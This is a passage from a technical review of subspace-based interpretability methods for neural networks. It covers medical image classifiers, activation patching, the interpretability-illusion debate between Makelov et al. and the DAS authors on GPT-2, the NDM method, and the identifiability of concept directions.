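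Few medical studies calculate how much a subspace or group of features contributes to a diagnosis. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) comes closest, explaining why a classifier chose one diagnosis over another. The classifier uses all 12 layers of DINOv3, without changing that network, and learns 12 visual patterns in each layer. Each of the 144 patterns has a fixed, non-negative weight for each diagnosis and a presence between 0 and 1 that varies by image. If a pattern has a presence of 0.5 and weights of 4 for melanoma and 1 for a harmless mole, it adds 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 to the melanoma logit's lead over the harmless-mole logit.

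A second training step groups the patterns into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles, whose patterns tend to vary in opposite directions. Each group corresponds to a subspace of the 144-dimensional space of presences, although some patterns can be divided between groups. A group's contribution to the logit gap between two diagnoses is the sum of its patterns' contributions. The groups' contributions and the difference in biases add up exactly to the gap, as in the linear formula from the first section.

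The exact sum is again a weak guarantee. Huang and colleagues report that it typically takes one to three axes to account for 80% of the positive contributions to a gap, compared with 15 to 27 individual patterns. Some of this reduction is automatic because there are at most six axes. The rest of the gain depends, as with MCD's subspaces, on whether a person can understand each axis as a single concept.

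They checked this for skin lesions using dermatologists' existing annotations of five visual structures. An image's positions on the six axes predicted these structures with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. This suggests that the axes and structures share information, but not that they match closely. The result was clearer for blood cells. The classifier learned from labels that merged five stages of maturation into two classes, but one axis still ordered the stages with a rank correlation of 0.87. Within one of the merged classes the correlation was 0.64, so the axis also represented differences missing from the labels.

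Huang and colleagues also planted a shortcut by drawing a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and 5% of the other lesions. On test images with the dots moved to other classes, accuracy was 58.1%. Removing the axis that carried most of the dot's evidence raised accuracy to 78.0%, while removing other axes did not help. As with the watermark in the carton images, this result is good evidence that a group of features affects decisions, but a green dot is much easier to isolate than a subtle sign of disease. Chest X-rays provided a natural example, in which one axis followed the patient's position during imaging. Sicker patients more often have their X-rays taken at the bedside, so a classifier can use position as a shortcut.

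NObSP addresses contributions from overlapping subspaces. It passes each input feature through the network separately and uses oblique projections to exclude the part of a feature's effect that the other features can explain. An interaction term captures whatever the separate features do not account for. The subspaces lie in a space with one axis per sample, so they are not subspaces of activation space like those in the bird and butterfly cases. For convolutional networks, Caicedo and colleagues treat each channel as a feature. Their test collections include skin lesions, but the explanations assign contributions to channels.

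### Evaluation by clinicians

Clinicians have tested few of these explanations. Bertrand and Cardei, Corbetta and colleagues, and Sengupta and Anastasio report no evaluation in which doctors judged the subspaces. Huang and colleagues used dermatologists' earlier annotations but note that no clinician has checked the axis names in a blinded test. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) found only a few studies of clinicians' views on explainable models of any kind. In one, ten radiologists saw several kinds of explanation for the detection of prostate lesions.

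Some studies use language models as judges instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses the medical model MedGemma to describe each feature from the images that activate it most. *MedConcept* (2026) uses another version of MedGemma to compare discovered concepts with radiology reports. General terms such as "patchy" were hard to verify because reports are often incomplete, so a concept can fail this check even if it describes something visible in the image.

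*Glyph* (2026) used matching radiology reports to automatically interpret 52.5% of the concepts from an imaging model. One uninterpreted concept was closely related to many laboratory results, so radiologists looked at the images that activated it and found patients with severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

*RadPRISM* (2026) trains a model to represent 19 chest X-ray concepts separately and includes the most systematic reader study among these works. Six radiology residents, supervised by two experienced radiologists, assessed 200 X-rays. For each concept, the model retrieved the three most similar descriptions from a database of report excerpts, and the average rate of correct descriptions was 0.78. This supports the claim that the separate representations match what radiologists see, but the test does not measure how much any representation contributes to a diagnosis.

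## Tests of whether a model uses a subspace

A subspace can match what a radiologist sees in an X-ray and still have no effect on the model's diagnosis. Testing for an effect requires changing the activations in the subspace. The butterfly study changed pixels instead, by removing patches of the image. The aircraft study changed activations, but it only suppressed features and never replaced their values with those from another image.

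Activation patching replaces part of one input's activation vector with the same part of another's. If **a** is the activation vector of the input under study, **a**_s comes from a second input (the source), and P projects onto the subspace, the patched vector is

**a**′ = **a** + P(**a**_s − **a**).

The rest of the network then runs on **a**′. If a subspace represents the orange and black texture of a monarch's wings, patching it from a monarch image's activation into an admiral image's should raise the monarch logit relative to the admiral logit. Researchers developed and debated this test mainly on language models, but the algebra is the same for image classifiers.

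### A change in the output without a normal route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change the output as expected even if the network does not normally use that subspace. The simplest case has two neurons. The output equals the second neuron's activation, which is 0 for every natural input. The first neuron's activation is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but it has no effect on the output.

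We now patch (−1, 0) with (1, 0) along the diagonal (1, 1). The difference between the two vectors is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1). The patched vector is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching along either axis alone or across the whole plane leaves the output at 0.

The diagonal is the sum of a disconnected axis, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and a dormant axis, which could affect the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation on the first axis to move the activation along the second, which can change the output.

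Exact contributions do not prevent this error. In a linear final layer with class weights **w**, patching changes the logit by

**w**·P(**a**_s − **a**) = (P**w**)·(P**a**_s) − (P**w**)·(P**a**),

which is the difference between the subspace's contributions for the two inputs. In the example, **w** is (0, 1). For the source (1, 0), the diagonal contributes 0.5 and the perpendicular direction (1, −1) contributes −0.5. For (−1, 0) the signs are reversed. The contributions add up correctly to 0 in both cases, but patching only the diagonal separates two contributions that always cancel.

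PRCA can select such a direction, because it looks for high relevance and ignores the negative relevance that cancels it.

Image classifiers have many disconnected directions. A final layer that maps 2,048 channels to logits for 200 bird species has at least 1,848 input dimensions that don't affect the logits. Which directions are dormant depends on the images an analyst chooses. For example, a direction that separates two owl species might hardly vary among photographs of sparrows.

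### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, repeat one name and stop where the other should follow, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The model solves this task partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Kevin Wang and others had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this signal to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and that heads in later layers use it to select a name.

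The earlier work had found no important role for the MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons between these two groups of heads. A matrix reduces the neurons' activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected from the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in these activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the model's output, here making the model choose the repeated name.

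The tests of the directions used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The logit gap is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, so a reduction of more than 100% means that the repeated name has the higher logit on average.

| Part patched | Reduction in logit gap (%) | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
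| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the learned MLP direction nearly halves the gap, but patching the whole layer slightly widens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so for the second test Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important later heads do not use. The residual-stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive.

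In another experiment, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Training can't have stored the position of a name in random weights, so the search must have constructed a route that the model didn't have. Searching for 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP gave much the same result, so the problem isn't limited to single directions.

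Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel. They consider this unlikely because their argument predicts similar directions in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained meaningful pairs that cancelled. They recommend searching for subspaces in places that all the information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking how a direction produces its effect.

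### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers do not use, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part. Losing the effect when that part is removed would then be weak evidence of an illusion.

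They make this argument with a toy network from the original paper. An input *x* produces hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third axis as the correct direction and (1, 1, 0) as the false one. If the activations for an input of 1 are patched with those for an input of 5, patching along the third axis gives (1, 0, 5) and patching along the false direction gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 5 in both cases.

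Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third axis, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. But this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line spanned by the remaining part, so they first rescale it to length 1. The output is then 5 again, contrary to a footnote in the reply that says rescaling would make the loss larger.

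The false direction also passes the rescaled test. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, and removing the disconnected part of any vector leaves only that direction. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. So neither version of the test identifies the correct direction in this network, which supports the reply's general point. In GPT-2, the connected part of the MLP's space has up to 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

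Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit gap with almost no effect on behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the percentage reduction in the gap by itself, but the average gap in this task was 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Nearly halving it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. As in the aircraft study, counting changed predictions misses such effects.

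Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues had learned directions in the larger GPT2-XL that changed the model's answer about a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. But they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

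Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same results. Their learned direction changed about 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore conclude that the residual stream contains the name's position, and neither believes that the MLP normally supplies it. They disagree about whether an effective direction in the MLP is an error of the method or a fact about the network's geometry. For explaining an ordinary decision, it matters more whether the network uses the direction on unmodified inputs.

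The repeated experiment also showed that the results depend heavily on which part of the network is studied. No direction within a single attention head of layer 8 changed any predictions. The two heads that the earlier work had singled out reached less than 20% even together, so the signal is spread across many heads.

### Dividing the whole space without labels

DAS needs a hypothesis about what to look for and uses the model's output to find it. Huang and Hahn's neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) needs no hypothesis and divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces using only the activation vectors.

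NDM rotates the activation vectors with a matrix R and cuts the new coordinates into blocks, one per subspace. In each block, it finds the nearest neighbour of every vector, considering only the coordinates in that block. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n distance(**h**_n in block *s*, its nearest neighbour in block *s*),

where N is the number of activation vectors and **h**_n is vector number *n* after rotation.

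Suppose a layer represents two independent yes-or-no properties, so its activation vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If each axis is its own subspace, every vector matches another vector on each axis, so the objective, which is the total distance to the nearest neighbours, is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each vector matches another on one axis but is 0.71 from its nearest neighbour on the other. This raises the objective to 0.71, so training would select the original axes.

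The method also has a justification in information theory. Distances between neighbours give an estimate of entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are. The dependence among the subspaces is

total correlation = Σ_s entropy(subspace *s*) − entropy(whole space).

Rotating the space doesn't change its total entropy, so making each subspace's projections more compact makes the subspaces less dependent on one another. Huang and Hahn present this link as a heuristic because the objective uses distances, while the entropy estimate uses their logarithms.

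NDM sets the size of each subspace by merging smaller ones, because the rotation doesn't determine it. For GPT-2 Small, it starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. During training, it regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and divides this estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold, continues training, and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

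### Known circuits and larger models

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on five pieces of information that earlier studies had located in GPT-2 Small. Four come from the name task, including the repeated name and its position. The fifth comes from sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when all the subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all of the effect.

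NDM scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random subspaces. In the year task, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest drop was 5.4 points, and eleven other subspaces lowered it by less than 2 points each. The results were less consistent for the repeated name, where the SAE clusters scored 0.74 on the unadjusted effects and NDM scored 0.50.

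The 0.71 is somewhat optimistic because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. The settings scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and 22 beat the SAE clusters, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing one particular setting. The number of subspaces NDM produced varied much more across settings, from 5 to 19 in layer 9.

One test for larger models uses prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks the model to complete the same statement. The model can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from its training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person made the model always use the answer in the prompt. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only the contextual evidence had no such effect. A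 separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying from the prompt. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mainly affected one of the two sources. These results suggest that the models use separate routes for information from the prompt and from training, but nobody had mapped the circuits of these two models in enough detail to confirm this.

Huang and Hahn respond to the concerns of Makelov and colleagues in an appendix. Their design reduces the risk because NDM doesn't use the output, so it can't choose a subspace for its effect on the output, and because the experiments patch the residual stream. Dividing the whole space into subspaces also makes another check possible. In the two-neuron example, patching the diagonal changes the output by 1, patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −1, and patching the whole plane changes it by 0. Large effects with opposite signs would therefore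 be a warning of the problem Makelov and colleagues describe. In the year task, all thirteen effects had the same sign.

Bird features could be harder for NDM to separate because it searches for independent subspaces. If blue napes and blue backs usually occur together, NDM may put them in one subspace even if the classifier uses them separately.

### Whether a second analysis would find the same subspaces

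A method is identifiable if its assumptions guarantee that it recovers the true components behind the data. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) studied this for single directions in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They assume that a few components, such as wingspan and beak length, generate each image. If **z** lists the components' values and the activation vector is **a** = D**z** for some invertible matrix D, the task is to find a matrix M such that the entries of M**a** are the components' values, up to scale and order.

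Without further assumptions, many different matrices can fit the data equally well. Leemann and colleagues adapted two existing guarantees, for PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), and proved two new ones, for disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

| Method | Assumptions about the components | Encoding in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions |
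| ICA | Statistically independent, at most one with a Gaussian distribution | Any invertible mixture |
| DMA | Small changes in different components affect different pixels | Any invertible mixture |
| IMA | Small changes have perpendicular effects on the pixels, and their relative strengths vary between images | Any invertible mixture |

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allow correlated components, which matters for birds because their features often occur together. DMA calculates how sensitive each direction is to every pixel, then adjusts the directions until no two are sensitive to the same pixels. Both methods also require the network to ignore changes in the image that do not come from the components. Leemann and colleagues recognise that most real images meet these conditions only approximately.

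Fine-grained classes are likely to violate some of the conditions behind the four guarantees. The colour and texture of a wing affect the same pixels, so they break DMA's main condition. IMA can handle some overlap, such as the colour and width of a single bar. Superposition is a problem for all four guarantees, because no invertible mixture can fit more components than the layer has dimensions.

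On synthetic pictures of bars, DMA and IMA each recovered the components perfectly when their conditions held. Results were weaker for a small network trained to classify coloured geometric shapes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the components were uncorrelated. When floor and background colours were correlated, DMA did best but scored at most 0.44.

Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a ResNet50 trained on CUB and extracted 30 concepts from a 512-dimensional space. One concept ranged from mostly black birds to white ones and matched the attribute "primary color: white". DMA's concepts usually matched the bird attributes more closely than those from PCA or ICA. But nobody knows the true components of bird photographs, so the experiment can't show that DMA recovered them. The theorems assume as many components as dimensions, so they don't directly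 cover a search for 30 concepts in 512 dimensions.

A subspace can be identifiable even when the directions inside it are not. If three perpendicular components have variances of 4, 1 and 1, PCA determines the first direction and the plane of the other two, but any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane fits equally well. Two analyses could therefore produce the same plane with different axes. This is a good reason to use subspaces as units, provided that researchers compare whole subspaces rather than their axes.

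### Checks for subspaces in image classifiers

A comparison with random subspaces of equal dimension shows how much of an effect comes from size alone. Just before a linear final layer, patching a random *k*-dimensional subspace produces, on average, k/n of the logit change from patching all *n* dimensions. For 128 of 512 dimensions, that is a quarter. This comparison is too lenient for a subspace found by searching for a large effect. A stricter control is to repeat the search in a layer with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did.

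Researchers should also check whether the patched activations stay within their natural range. In the two-neuron example, the patch gives the second neuron a value that it never has on natural inputs. Checking each neuron separately isn't enough, because a combination of ordinary values can be unnatural. But rejecting every new combination would also rule out the correct direction in the toy network, where no natural input produces (1, 0, 5). Patching the whole layer avoids the problem, since the result is a real activation vector. If patching a subspace has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, that effect needs further explanation. For birds, the source and target positions should show the same body part, because otherwise a patch could put wing activations at a position that shows sky. CUB's part labels make this matching possible.

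Repeated runs should use different starting points, image samples and settings. The principal angles between the resulting subspaces can then be compared with those between random subspaces of the same dimension to check whether the runs agree. Agreement is necessary for a reliable explanation, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the subspace. For example, PCA finds the same directions every time on the same data, including directions of variation that have no effect on any logit.

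Researchers can use held-out classes to test whether a subspace represents a general property or only fits the species used to find it. If they find a subspace for wing bars using some species, patching it should also shift the logit gap between other species that differ in their wing bars. This test guards against the overfitting that Wu and colleagues criticised in the experiment on facts. It may not expose a dormant route, because the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 also worked on new names and sentences.
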